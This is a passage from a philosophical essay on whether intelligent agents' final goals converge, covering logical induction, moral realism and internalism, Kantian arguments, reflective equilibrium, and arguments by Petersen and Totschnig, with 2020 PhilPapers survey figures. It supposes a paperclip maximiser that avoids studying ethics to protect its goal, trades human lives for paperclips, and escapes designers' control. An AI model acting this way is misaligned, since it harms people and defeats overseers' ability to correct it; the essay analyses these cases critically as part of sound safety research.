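Taylor's next argument uses a theory of how to reason about mathematics with limited time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Computer programs trade these shares while a theorem prover slowly settles which statements are true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each.

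Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities eventually settle and become consistent with one another. The probabilities of theorems approach 1 and those of contradictions approach 0, but the probabilities of statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute settle strictly between 0 and 1. Taylor takes this as evidence against full convergence, since consistency still allows different final probabilities for these undecidable statements. She also takes it as evidence against orthogonality, because nobody can tell in general which statements are undecidable, and their probabilities still shift as the inductor makes its beliefs consistent.

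To connect this with goals, Taylor imagines adding statements about utility to the language. Suppose "paperclips are better than staples" costs 80 cents, "staples are better than thumbtacks" 90 cents, and "paperclips are better than thumbtacks" only 30 cents. If the first two are true, so is the third. A trader can buy the third for 30 cents and bet against the first two for 20 and 10 cents. At least one of these bets must win, so the trader pays 60 cents and gets back at least $1. To stop this, the inductor has to change its prices. Taylor interprets this as the inductor changing its values by thinking.

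But the inductor could raise the third price or lower either of the others, just as an agent with circular preferences could repair them in several ways. The example also assumes that the agent treats its goal as something to find out about. A person who wonders whether she cares more about honesty or kindness may be doing this, but a machine that just counts paperclips isn't. It could use logical induction for its beliefs without changing its counting rule. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is impractical and doesn't make decisions, so their theorems don't establish how an agent would handle its goals. Taylor can still reply that the machine's beliefs are not fully constrained, since two such machines could both want paperclips and disagree forever about some unprovable statement that affects how to make them.

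### Symmetries that thinking reveals

People sometimes change their values when they notice that two things they treated differently are alike. Suppose someone thinks she will survive only if her future body has the same atoms as her present one. She then learns that swapping one carbon atom for another leaves the physical configuration exactly the same, so her preference for the same atoms no longer distinguishes between any two outcomes. Taylor lists other conclusions that seem strange at first but are more popular among people who have thought about them, for example that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious, or that most people are far too cautious about bets. She expects a superintelligence to find many more such symmetries, and doubts that we can always describe the result as learning new facts while wanting the same things.

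People who think more about such questions accept these conclusions more often, but this is weak evidence because those who already found the conclusions attractive may have been more likely to keep thinking. The conclusions can also be alarming. A commenter on Dai's essay mentions two people whose compassion for suffering animals led them to want to exterminate nearly all of those animals.

Noticing that two things are alike also doesn't determine how much to value them. Suppose you value your own survival at 10 and the survival of a perfect copy at 0, and then decide that there is no relevant difference between them. You could value both at 10, both at 0 or both at 5. You have a reason to treat two things alike only if they share what you care about. A paperclip maximiser may notice that paperclips and staples are both bent pieces of wire, but this gives it no reason to value staples, because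 it never cared about bent wire in general.

### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. The example of two agents planning for rain and sun showed this for one pair of plans, and a short calculation shows that it holds for every choice. Suppose there are two possible worlds with probability ½ each, and action a has utility U₁(a) in the first and U₂(a) in the second. Its expected utility is

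EU(a) = ½U₁(a) + ½U₂(a)

Now raise the probability of the first world to ⅔, which leaves ⅓ for the second, and halve every utility in the first world:

EU′(a) = ⅔ × ½U₁(a) + ⅓U₂(a) = ⅓U₁(a) + ⅓U₂(a) = ⅔ × EU(a)

Every action's expected utility is ⅔ of what it was, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The ranking also stays the same with any number of worlds if we multiply the probability of each world by any positive number, divide the utilities in that world by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

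New evidence about which world is real doesn't help us tell the two agents apart either. Suppose both see something that is four times as likely in the first world as in the second. The first agent's probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the second agent's become 8/9 and 1/9. The second agent still halves utilities in the first world, so its expected utilities are now 5/9 of the first agent's, and the two still make the same choices. Offering them bets in paperclips wouldn't reveal a difference, because accepting or declining a bet is also a choice.

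Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's argument from payment replaces a desire for paperclips with a strange belief that aliens will pay for them, which leads to the same actions. But that belief may change as the planner becomes more intelligent. She might come to doubt that the aliens will pay, or revise her view of what they would accept as a paperclip.

So choices alone don't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals, but the agent may still keep them separate internally. If a program stores its probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, a programmer can read both, and learning may rewrite only the first. An observer can also get some evidence from how the agent's choices change as it learns. Suppose the worlds are rainy and sunny days, the same choice comes up every morning, and it rains half the time. To keep matching the first agent, the second would have to expect rain with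 probability ⅔ however many days it had seen. If it learned from experience like a normal forecaster, its probability would fall to ½ while it still cared half as much about rainy days, so it would start to choose differently.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* describes a way to separate an agent's values from its beliefs in principle. It starts from Richard Jeffrey's idea that the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability. Suppose "I'll get a present" could mean a book, which you value at 10, or socks, which you value at 2. If the book is three times as likely, the present is worth 8. If you learn that the socks are three times as likely, it is worth 4, though your tastes haven't changed. To remove the effect of beliefs, we can look at maximally specific propositions, which leave nothing open.

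An agent's division between beliefs and goals works only as long as its ontology stays fixed. "There is a diamond in the box" may be as specific as the old model allows, but once the agent learns chemistry, that statement covers several possibilities. The agent then has to decide whether it wanted diamonds themselves or wanted them because of a belief about what diamonds were. This is the strongest part of Taylor's case, because an agent can clearly separate its beliefs from its goals and still have to redraw the line when it learns something new.

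### Why the starting goal still matters

Even if Taylor is right that goals change, agents that start with different goals can still end up with different goals. This is an important difference from the view that intelligence makes every agent good. If an agent that starts with the goal of making paperclips ends up with a refined version of that goal, and an agent that starts with the goal of human welfare ends up with a refined version of that one, a builder still has good reason to choose the starting goal carefully.

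Taylor replies that the choice has less influence than people assume, because only a translation of the original goal lasts. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the difference between goals survives translation. Two goals that start 100 points apart on some scale would end up 50 apart if translation removed half of the difference, and 5 apart if it removed 95%. Taylor's rough guess is that values are about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which would mean that they nearly converge. She admits that the question behind this number is unclear, and none of her arguments supports a figure. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that beliefs and values are entangled and also claims that the change has a definite direction, but ontological change alone doesn't supply one.

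A change of world-model can alter a final goal, and it favours goals whose concepts survive in many different models. But the new goal depends heavily on the old one and on how the agent translates it, so a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have little reason to end up wanting the same thing as they learn more about the world.

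## Whether knowledge of moral truth would change an agent's goals

Moral facts might be an exception. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants staples can both learn quantum physics and go on wanting different things. But if both learned that they ought to be helping people, perhaps both would start to. The argument has four steps:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes.
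2. A capable enough reasoner would discover them.
3. Grasping them moves any mind to act on them.
4. So a capable enough reasoner's final goals would change to fit them.

Moral realism alone doesn't establish that an agent would learn moral truths, because those truths could be impossible to discover or useless to a machine. A paperclip maximiser will study what people believe about morality, because that helps it predict them. But it doesn't need to know whether those beliefs are true, just as a bank robber doesn't need to know whether the guard is right to disapprove of stealing.

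The third step is universalist moral internalism, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from what philosophers now usually mean by "internalism". On the usual view, when I call something right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. If a woman says she ought to give to charity but has no inclination to, we may doubt that she believes it. This view sets a condition for having a moral belief, but it doesn't guarantee that every intelligent mind will have one. A machine could know everything people say about charity without forming a moral belief in this sense.

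The fourth step also doesn't follow automatically from the third, because a new motive can be too weak to change what the agent does. Suppose the machine values a paperclip at 1, and moral insight gives it a new desire that makes each human life worth 10. A factory that makes a million paperclips but kills 100 people still has a net value of 999,000, so the machine builds it. Moral knowledge would make the machine safe or kind only if the new motive were strong enough to outweigh its desire for paperclips.

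### Kant, Hume and an intelligence explosion

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked how an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines, would differ depending on whether rationality constrains values. David Hume thought that a system could value anything, however rational it was. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent machines are also more rational, a machine might reject the values its builders gave it as irrational. Builders would then find it harder to control what later systems value, but those systems might have better values. Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion with it.

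Chalmers saw several ways the Kantian argument from intelligence to morality could fail. Intelligence might not bring rationality, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Values could also depend on intelligence without improving as intelligence increases. Chalmers leaned toward Hume, though he said he couldn't be certain.

### Whether agents have to value humanity

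In her version of the Kantian view, Christine Korsgaard tries to show how reason leads to morality. She starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a doctor or a friend. A doctor can stop caring about being a doctor and lose the reasons that came with it, but she can't give up every such identity, because she would then have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that the doctor needs some identity simply because she is able to reflect, and that if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value being a creature with this ability. Kant called the ability "humanity", and Korsgaard argues that anyone who values it in herself must value it in other people too.

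"Humanity" here means the power to choose one's ends, so a machine might have it. If Korsgaard is right, a machine that reflected on its desire for paperclips, or for anything else, would be committed to respecting us.

The step from valuing one's own power to choose to valuing other people's is hard to defend, though. A paperclip maximiser might value its own power to choose only because it leads to paperclips, just as it values its power supply. It would then value other people's power to choose only when that also leads to paperclips. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, raises two related problems for Kantian views: no definite facts about what to do follow from agency alone, and a theory that starts from the isolated individual can't explain why morality is social. Samuel proposes a more social conception of agency to deal with the second problem. This conception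 may fit humans, who learn to reason among other people, but nothing guarantees that it will fit a machine.

David Enoch (2006) raises a more fundamental objection in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever agents supposedly can't do without. If we tell it that it must value humanity to count as an agent, it can answer that it is happy not to count. Similarly, someone who moves her bishops like rooks isn't playing chess, but if she doesn't mind that, the rules of chess give her no reason to stop.

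Some of Korsgaard's allies reply that agency is inescapable, since anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already acting as one. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that the objection is overrated, because both sides misunderstand where agency's norms get their authority.

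These replies may succeed on the question of what agents ought to do. But predicting a machine's behaviour requires knowing whether a shmagent could plan as well as an agent. If the standard for agency is demanding, a machine could fall short of it and still plan well enough to run a steelworks. If anything that can run a steelworks is an agent, it is hard to see how valuing humanity could follow from being an agent.

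### Whether fully rational agents would agree

Michael Smith holds that what you have reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, meaning that you knew the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had coherent desires. He also claims that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. His evidence is that people who argue patiently about morality often come to agree.

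For Smith, this convergence is part of what makes moral claims true. If fully rational agents wouldn't converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes. He therefore needs evidence for convergence that doesn't already assume such facts, or his argument is circular. The agreement he points to is among humans, who have similar needs and upbringings, so it is poor evidence about a machine whose original goal was to make paperclips.

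Sharon Street thinks that fully coherent agents could want appalling or ridiculous things. A standard example is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun, knows all the facts and has no conflicts among his values. Street defends a form of constructivism, a family of theories on which agents' own standpoints or procedures determine what is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls her form Humean. Schwartz and Velasco quote her as holding that a normative claim is true if it follows "from within the practical point of view". If nothing in Caligula's point of view counts against torture, he seems to have a reason to torture.

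Many philosophers take this to refute Street. Schwartz and Velasco object for a different reason, arguing that even "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" doesn't follow from Ann's own point of view, or from the point of view of agents in general, so Street's theory can't account for the ordinary reasons she accepts. But even if Street is wrong about what makes normative claims true, Smith still has to show that a coherent and well-informed Caligula is impossible, by identifying a mistake that such a Caligula must be making. He has to do the same for a coherent paperclip maximiser, which satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory if its utility is bounded.

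### Whether some desires are irrational in themselves

Parfit would say that consistent preferences aren't enough to make an agent rational. He imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man may have consistent preferences and know all the facts, but the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on another day. If his preference is irrational, a desire for paperclips may be too. A paperclip maximiser cares about one shape of bent wire and is indifferent to another that is almost the same, which looks just as arbitrary.

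*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) criticises Street's defence of the man. Street considers two ways to fill in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. All week he plans to have a painful operation on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he tries to get out of it, as if a new person had taken over his body. In the other, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and suggests that he might feel calmly detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Described this way, he seems much less irrational.

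Indy may not really be suffering on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preferences might therefore reflect a difference in how pain feels. To rule this out, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will believe it is Wednesday and feel the full horror of the pain. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

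This is a good reply to Street, but it does little to show that a paperclip maximiser would change. The man who picks Tuesday is still possible, and calling him irrational doesn't make him pick Wednesday. Parfit himself thought that a fact could give someone a reason to act without moving them. The man also cares about pain on six days of the week, so he could ask what is different about the seventh. A paperclip maximiser can't reason from the same starting point, because it doesn't care about anyone's pain on any day.

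### Reason and impartial benevolence

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution explains why people believe their own good and their children's is especially important, and that it could have produced this belief whether or not it was true. But they argue that evolution can't easily explain a principle they take from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. An animal that cared as much for strangers as for its own young would have left fewer descendants. They conclude that people arrived at this principle by reasoning. A machine with no evolved favouritism might find the principle easier to accept than we do.

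However, a paperclip maximiser could be perfectly impartial and still turn everyone into paperclips, if it gave every person's welfare, and any welfare of its own, a weight of 0. Sidgwick's further claim that a rational being should aim at the good in general would rule out weights of 0. A maximiser might be able to follow every step of his reasoning for that claim. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer are arguing about which moral beliefs are justified, and a justified belief about the good changes what the maximiser does only if the maximiser cares about the good.

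### An agent that asks only factual questions

Hume complained that writers on morality slip from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. You can see through the window that it is sunny, but to conclude that you ought to go outside, you also need to assume something like "it's better to be warm than cold".

Yudkowsky's argument uses this distinction but doesn't require Hume to be right that an "ought" never follows from facts alone. It only requires that we can work out facts, such as whether it is sunny, without first settling what is better than what. A paperclip maximiser can then choose its actions by answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would lead to and which action would lead to a lot of them. It could predict extremely accurately what philosophers will say about goodness without ever considering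 goodness when it decides what to do. It has no view about the value of human life, so if it takes someone apart to make paperclips, it isn't disagreeing with them about that value.

An intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips chooses its actions by predicting how many paperclips they would lead to, not by judging whether they are justified. It evaluates new code for itself in the same way, and the correct prediction doesn't depend on ethics. Even if the machine recognized that doing good is better justified than making paperclips, this wouldn't give it a reason to change its goal. Its behavior therefore isn't evidence about whether doing good is better justified. A moral realist can accept that the machine could exist and say that what it does is terribly wrong.

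A universalist internalist can't so easily accept an intelligent machine that understands morality but is indifferent to it. She could deny that the machine is intelligent or that it "truly understands" morality, but this wouldn't affect what it can do. More boldly, she could claim that its indifference must handicap it somewhere, for example by making it worse at science, but she would then have to say where. Or she could conclude that nothing is really right or wrong, because a moral truth would have to move everyone and no moral claim moves the machine. It seems much easier to give up the claim that moral truths must move everyone. Yudkowsky says he knows of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who still defends that claim, although he is a leading advocate of the opposing view.

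Such a machine is possible, but people may build other kinds of minds. Chalmers thought that designs that keep values separate from reasoning are certainly possible, at least in limited systems. He doubted that all AI systems would work this way, and he wasn't sure that humans do. A system trained on human writing might learn moral concepts along with some of the motivation they give people, and become kinder as it understood them better. But its training would then explain that motivation. If the writing had praised cruelty, the system might have been drawn to cruelty, even though the moral truth about cruelty would have been the same.

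### Whether an agent would avoid finding out

Suppose moral knowledge does convert whoever acquires it to moral goals. A paperclip maximiser that suspected this would have the same reason to avoid ethics as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. Suppose it expects to make 1 million paperclips. Studying ethics would help it bargain with people and raise the total to 1.05 million, but there is a 20% chance that it would be converted and make none. Its expected total if it studies is 0.8 × 1.05 million, or 840,000 paperclips, so it would not study ethics. It would take the risk only if it thought the chance of conversion was below about 4.8%. Even then, it might prefer to have a separate program predict how people will behave, without looking into the reasons itself.

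The more reliably moral knowledge changes goals, the more reason an agent with other goals has to avoid acquiring it. Strengthening the third step of the argument from moral realism, that moral knowledge would change an agent's goals, therefore weakens the second step, that the agent would acquire this knowledge.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that if moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them, people might prefer not to learn moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. They think this may be part of why we dislike lectures about how much we ought to give to charity.

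A realist has two good answers. First, an agent can avoid a subject only if it already knows that the subject is dangerous, and a machine might come across moral truths long before it could foresee their effect on its goals. Second, the truths might be hard to avoid. If one of them is that agony is bad, a machine might learn it just by coming to understand people well enough to deal with them.

She could also argue that if the machine fears studying ethics, it already has reason to think paperclips are worthless. An investor who is sure that a company's accounts would convince her it is bankrupt should sell her shares before reading them. In the same way, an agent that is sure ethics would convince it that paperclips are worthless should conclude now that they are. This argument works only for an agent whose goal rests on a belief that paperclips are valuable. A machine that chooses actions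 only by how many paperclips they produce has no such belief to correct. It expects that studying ethics would change what it does and so lead to fewer paperclips.

Moral realists can add that wilful ignorance about morality is itself irrational or wrong. This may be true, but an agent that doesn't yet care about being moral has no more reason to care about this than it has to care about morality itself.

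### Whether people would converge

An agent that wants to do whatever is best would welcome moral inquiry. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways in which Alice might want to do what is best. She might want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but keep helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and change her plans when she found out what that was. Philosophers call the second motive a desire for the good *de dicto*. If Alice has it, learning a moral truth changes her instrumental goals but not her final goal.

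Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to have the correct moral view and a strong desire of this kind, given good conditions for reflection. This would require convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating. They think it is unlikely, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought it so likely that even a global dictator might well bring about an excellent future.

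People today agree on a lot, but much of this agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful whatever you ultimately value. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might think a terrible waste. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Small differences in how they reflect could lead to much larger disagreements as they do more of it, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

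Past moral progress isn't strong evidence of convergence on the truth either. People judge the past by today's values, so they will naturally think values have improved. Some moral agreement has also come from pressure. In 1890, after the US federal government had pushed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Where a group won better treatment by campaigning for it, the same process can't help chickens, because they can't organise or strike.

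Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, which would resolve some moral disagreement. But people might use AI advisers the way politicians usually use human ones, choosing those who share their outlook and asking them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the most common attitude today would be to find the idea of reflecting on the good senseless, to expect one's views to survive reflection unchanged, or to see the person one might become after it as unpleasantly alien. People who strongly disliked the advice of their future, more reflective selves probably wouldn't follow it.

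The main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct moral view may be so strange that people who discover it won't want to act on it. If realism is false, morality may stay closer to what each person already cares about, but there is little reason to expect different people to arrive at the same view. Even two classical utilitarians could want very different futures if they disagreed slightly about which experiences are best or which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

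The realist half of the dilemma depends on the truth being strange. If the truth were mostly familiar, people would find it much easier to act on, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider their kind of convergence more likely if realism is true. Still, finding out what is right often isn't enough to make people do it. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion, around 6% of that return, though many of them presumably believe they should give more.

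Moorhouse and MacAskill write mainly about people, who start with much in common. If convergence depends on starting points, it is less likely for machines with goals unlike ours.

### What philosophers believe

Specialists have long thought about the first and third steps, and the 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives some evidence of whether they agree. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results. The percentages below count those who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one view, and some gave other answers.

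| Question | Views |
|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| Moral motivation | Internalism 41.0%, externalism 39.3% |
| Practical reason | Aristotelian 38.7%, Humean 30.6%, Kantian 18.9% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |

Externalism about moral motivation is the view that you can sincerely judge something wrong and be no less inclined to do it. The first step of the argument, moral realism, has majority support, while philosophers are evenly split on internalism. We can't tell from these totals how many accept both. It could be anywhere between 3% and 41%, ignoring slight differences in who answered each question. Even those people may accept only the usual kind of internalism, since the survey didn't ask whether moral truths would motivate every possible mind.

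Philosophers' views seem to have shifted somewhat over time, but not towards the argument as a whole. In a group of leading departments, support for realism rose from 56.4% in 2009 to 59.9% in 2020, while support for internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6% (on a stricter count than the one in the table). Philosophers who took both surveys mostly hadn't changed their minds much in eleven years. They also remain divided over what morality requires, which is a problem for the view that careful reasoners readily discover it.

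The survey also has serious limits as evidence. More than three quarters of the people invited didn't complete it, and 80% of those who did identified with the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking departments. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* shows that respondents were asked to choose between moral anti-realism and moral realism, with no definitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that academic philosophers often count subjectivism, the view that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, as a weak form of realism. If some respondents did so, fewer than 62.1% accept the first step as stated here. In an online discussion titled *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*, one participant agrees that philosophers understood the question in different ways, but doubts that more than a very small minority meant a version of realism so weak that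 a critic of realism could accept it.

Expert moral judgement can also depend on morally irrelevant things, such as the order of questions. The survey asked whether you should divert a runaway trolley and whether you should push a man in front of one. Among philosophers who wouldn't push him and gave a definite answer about diverting the trolley, 67.1% would divert it if they had seen the question about pushing first, compared with 83.6% if they had seen it second. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't offer their figures as a guide to the truth.

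Moral realism doesn't imply that moral knowledge would motivate every mind that acquired it, and a paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is a convincing counterexample to that claim. If moral knowledge did motivate every such mind, and strongly enough, it would determine much of the content of a capable agent's final goals. Moral truth could still make a large difference to an agent that already wants to do what is right, or whose training has made moral reasons attractive to it, but it gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to stop.

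## Reflection that starts from the agent's own values

An agent can have reasons to revise its goals even if no moral truth determines what it should end up wanting. It may find that two things it wants conflict, or that it has never worked out exactly what it wants, and resolve this using standards it already holds. If different agents did this for long enough, they might come to want similar things or different ones.

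### Adjusting principles and judgements until they fit

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of this kind of revision, which he called reflective equilibrium. You start with your judgements about what is right, often in particular cases, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you change one of them, and you continue until they all fit. For example, if you believe that people should always keep their promises, but think it right to miss a lunch you promised to attend to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you will probably change the principle. If you believe that suffering is bad whoever suffers, but have never minded how farmers treat hens, you might change your judgement about the hens.

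The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, you make only minor corrections to the judgements you started with. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, you consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for it, and you may give up any judgement. Rawls left open whether this would radically change a person's sense of justice. He doubted that anyone could finish considering all the arguments, so in practice the result depends on which ones a person has come across.

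The result may also depend on which judgements you admit at the start. Rawls suggested discarding those you have little confidence in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality but isn't confident about it. If he discards that judgement, he may never find the principle that would have supported it.

"Fit" here means more than obeying the formal axioms of coherence. An older encyclopedia entry, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, says that consistency is a weak requirement and that some of your beliefs should also support or explain others. It adds that an equilibrium may not be stable, because new thoughts can upset it.

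### How the order of reflection can matter

Suppose a woman is equally confident of three things:

- It is fine to kill pigs for the pleasure of eating them.
- It is wrong to kill dogs for the pleasure of eating them.
- Pigs and dogs don't differ in any way that matters here.

Suppose someone is inclined to judge that killing dogs for food is wrong, that killing pigs for food is acceptable, and that the two animals are too similar to be treated differently. Any two of these judgements can be true together, but not all three. She considers them one at a time and rejects any that conflicts with what she has already accepted. If she starts with the judgement about dogs and then considers the similarity, she concludes that killing pigs for food is wrong and gives up bacon. If she starts with the judgement about pigs and then considers the similarity, she concludes that there is nothing wrong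 with eating dogs.

Either way, her judgements now fit together. If she later reconsiders the one she rejected, it will conflict with the two she kept, so she will reject it again. She could also have thought about pigs and dogs first and decided that there must be some difference between them. The same starting judgements and rule can therefore lead to three different end points.

The order would matter less if she were much surer of one judgement than of the others, since she could keep that one. But many people have no such judgement, and even professional philosophers gave different answers to trolley problems depending on which question came first.

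Computer models give some idea of how far this problem extends. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun) represents an agent by a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) simulates a formal model and finds that reflection increases agreement but doesn't lead to a unique result. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models a whole community. Each agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely converges on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the agents deliberate.

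These findings are compatible, since people can come closer together and still stop at many different places. The agents in such models are much simpler than people or advanced AI systems, so we can't infer from the findings how much real agents would disagree. But the findings are a reason not to assume that agents who all reach an equilibrium will reach the same one.

### Petersen's argument from unclear goals

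Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that reflection of this kind might make a superintelligence ethical. He begins by pointing out that most goals are unclear. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has to determine whether staples count, whether a paperclip still counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or would snap on first use, and whether anything counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

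But it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. A machine can learn that mining is a good instrumental goal by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. If it checks its final goal against some further standard, that standard looks like its real final goal, and without such a standard any change it makes to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) lists it among the philosophical problems facing anyone who wants machines to learn our values.

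Petersen answers that an agent can use coherence as its standard. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to resolve the conflict somehow. People also seem to learn what they want by making vague aims more specific. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we could equally say that he has found a better way to get the happiness he always wanted or that he has a new final goal. Petersen doubts there is a sharp line between the two.

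The rest of the argument extends coherence from the machine to everyone else:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out, so it needs them to share its goals.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. Both belong to what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread", a series of agents connected by their goals.
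3. The thread also runs backwards. The machine aims its successors at its goals, and it can see that its designers aimed it at theirs, so it should take their intentions into account in working out what it wants.
4. The designers belong to threads of their own, which connect them to other people. The machine therefore has to look for coherence among everyone's goals, and doing that is very close to ethical reasoning.

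Step 4 is meant to deal with bad designers. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who wants revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, so she builds the machine to turn everyone into paperclips. The machine wouldn't simply adopt her plan, because it would see that her goals are connected to other people's too.

The argument depends on step 3, which Petersen says is his own addition to claims Bostrom already accepts. A paperclip maximiser has a good reason to look forwards along the thread, because its successors' goals will affect how many paperclips there are, but it has no similar reason to look backwards. Suppose its goal counts any wire of the right shape as a paperclip, and it learns that its designers wanted paperclips only for holding paper together. Knowing this helps it predict that they will object to its plans, but doesn't change how many paperclips each plan would produce.

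People can also understand what their makers intended without sharing the intention. A woman may know that her parents had children so that somebody would take over the farm, and she may expect her own children to finish the book she is writing. She can still sell the farm without being inconsistent.

The blurred line between a paperclip maximiser and other agents doesn't give the machine a reason to care about them. Someone who cares about herself may come to care more about others if she decides that nothing deep separates her from them. But a paperclip maximiser never cared about itself in that way, which is why it would accept being replaced by a better paperclip maker.

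Petersen's argument works better for a machine that hasn't settled what it wants. If it doesn't know whether useless paperclips count, it could ask what its designers had in mind, but it could also adopt the shortest definition or the one that lets it make the most paperclips. Each of these rules would leave it with a coherent goal, so coherence alone doesn't favour the designers' intentions. If the designers built the machine to treat their intentions as the standard, it might respect their goals much as Petersen hopes, but it would do so because of how they built it, not because coherence required it.

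Petersen is cautious about his conclusion. He admits that if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn and "we would still be in serious trouble". He also points out that several plausible claims are less plausible together. He lists five that he attributes to Bostrom and adds one of his own. If the six were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 30%, which is also the chance he gives of superintelligences automatically being ethical. The weakness of step 3 suggests that 30% is too high, at least for machines that nobody has designed to care about what their makers meant.

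### Whether an agent would ask what its goal is for

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that even Petersen's exactly specified paperclip wouldn't keep a goal fixed. A metre, for example, is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second. This definition depends on definitions of light, vacuum and second, which depend on others, and all of them rest on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong.

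This is the problem of changing world-models again, and how much it matters depends on how far the meaning shifts. The metre is a reassuring example, because when scientists adopted the present definition in 1983, they chose the fraction to keep the metre as close as possible to its old length. Totschnig replies that a superhuman AI's picture of the world might be stranger than any in human history, and he admits that his judgement about how far goals would shift is speculative.

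He regards his other argument as incontrovertible. He says that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its force from some value it serves, and that a goal without one is "irrelevant and moot". So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised, even if we gave it others, and it could reconsider the goal it started with. He concludes that fears of a paperclip maximiser and hopes of keeping a superintelligence under our control are both unfounded.

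Much of Totschnig's argument depends on the premise that a goal has no force unless a further value supports it. If that applies to every value, each one needs another to support it, and the series never ends. If the series can stop at a value that needs no support, such as happiness, Totschnig has to explain why making paperclips can't be such a value.

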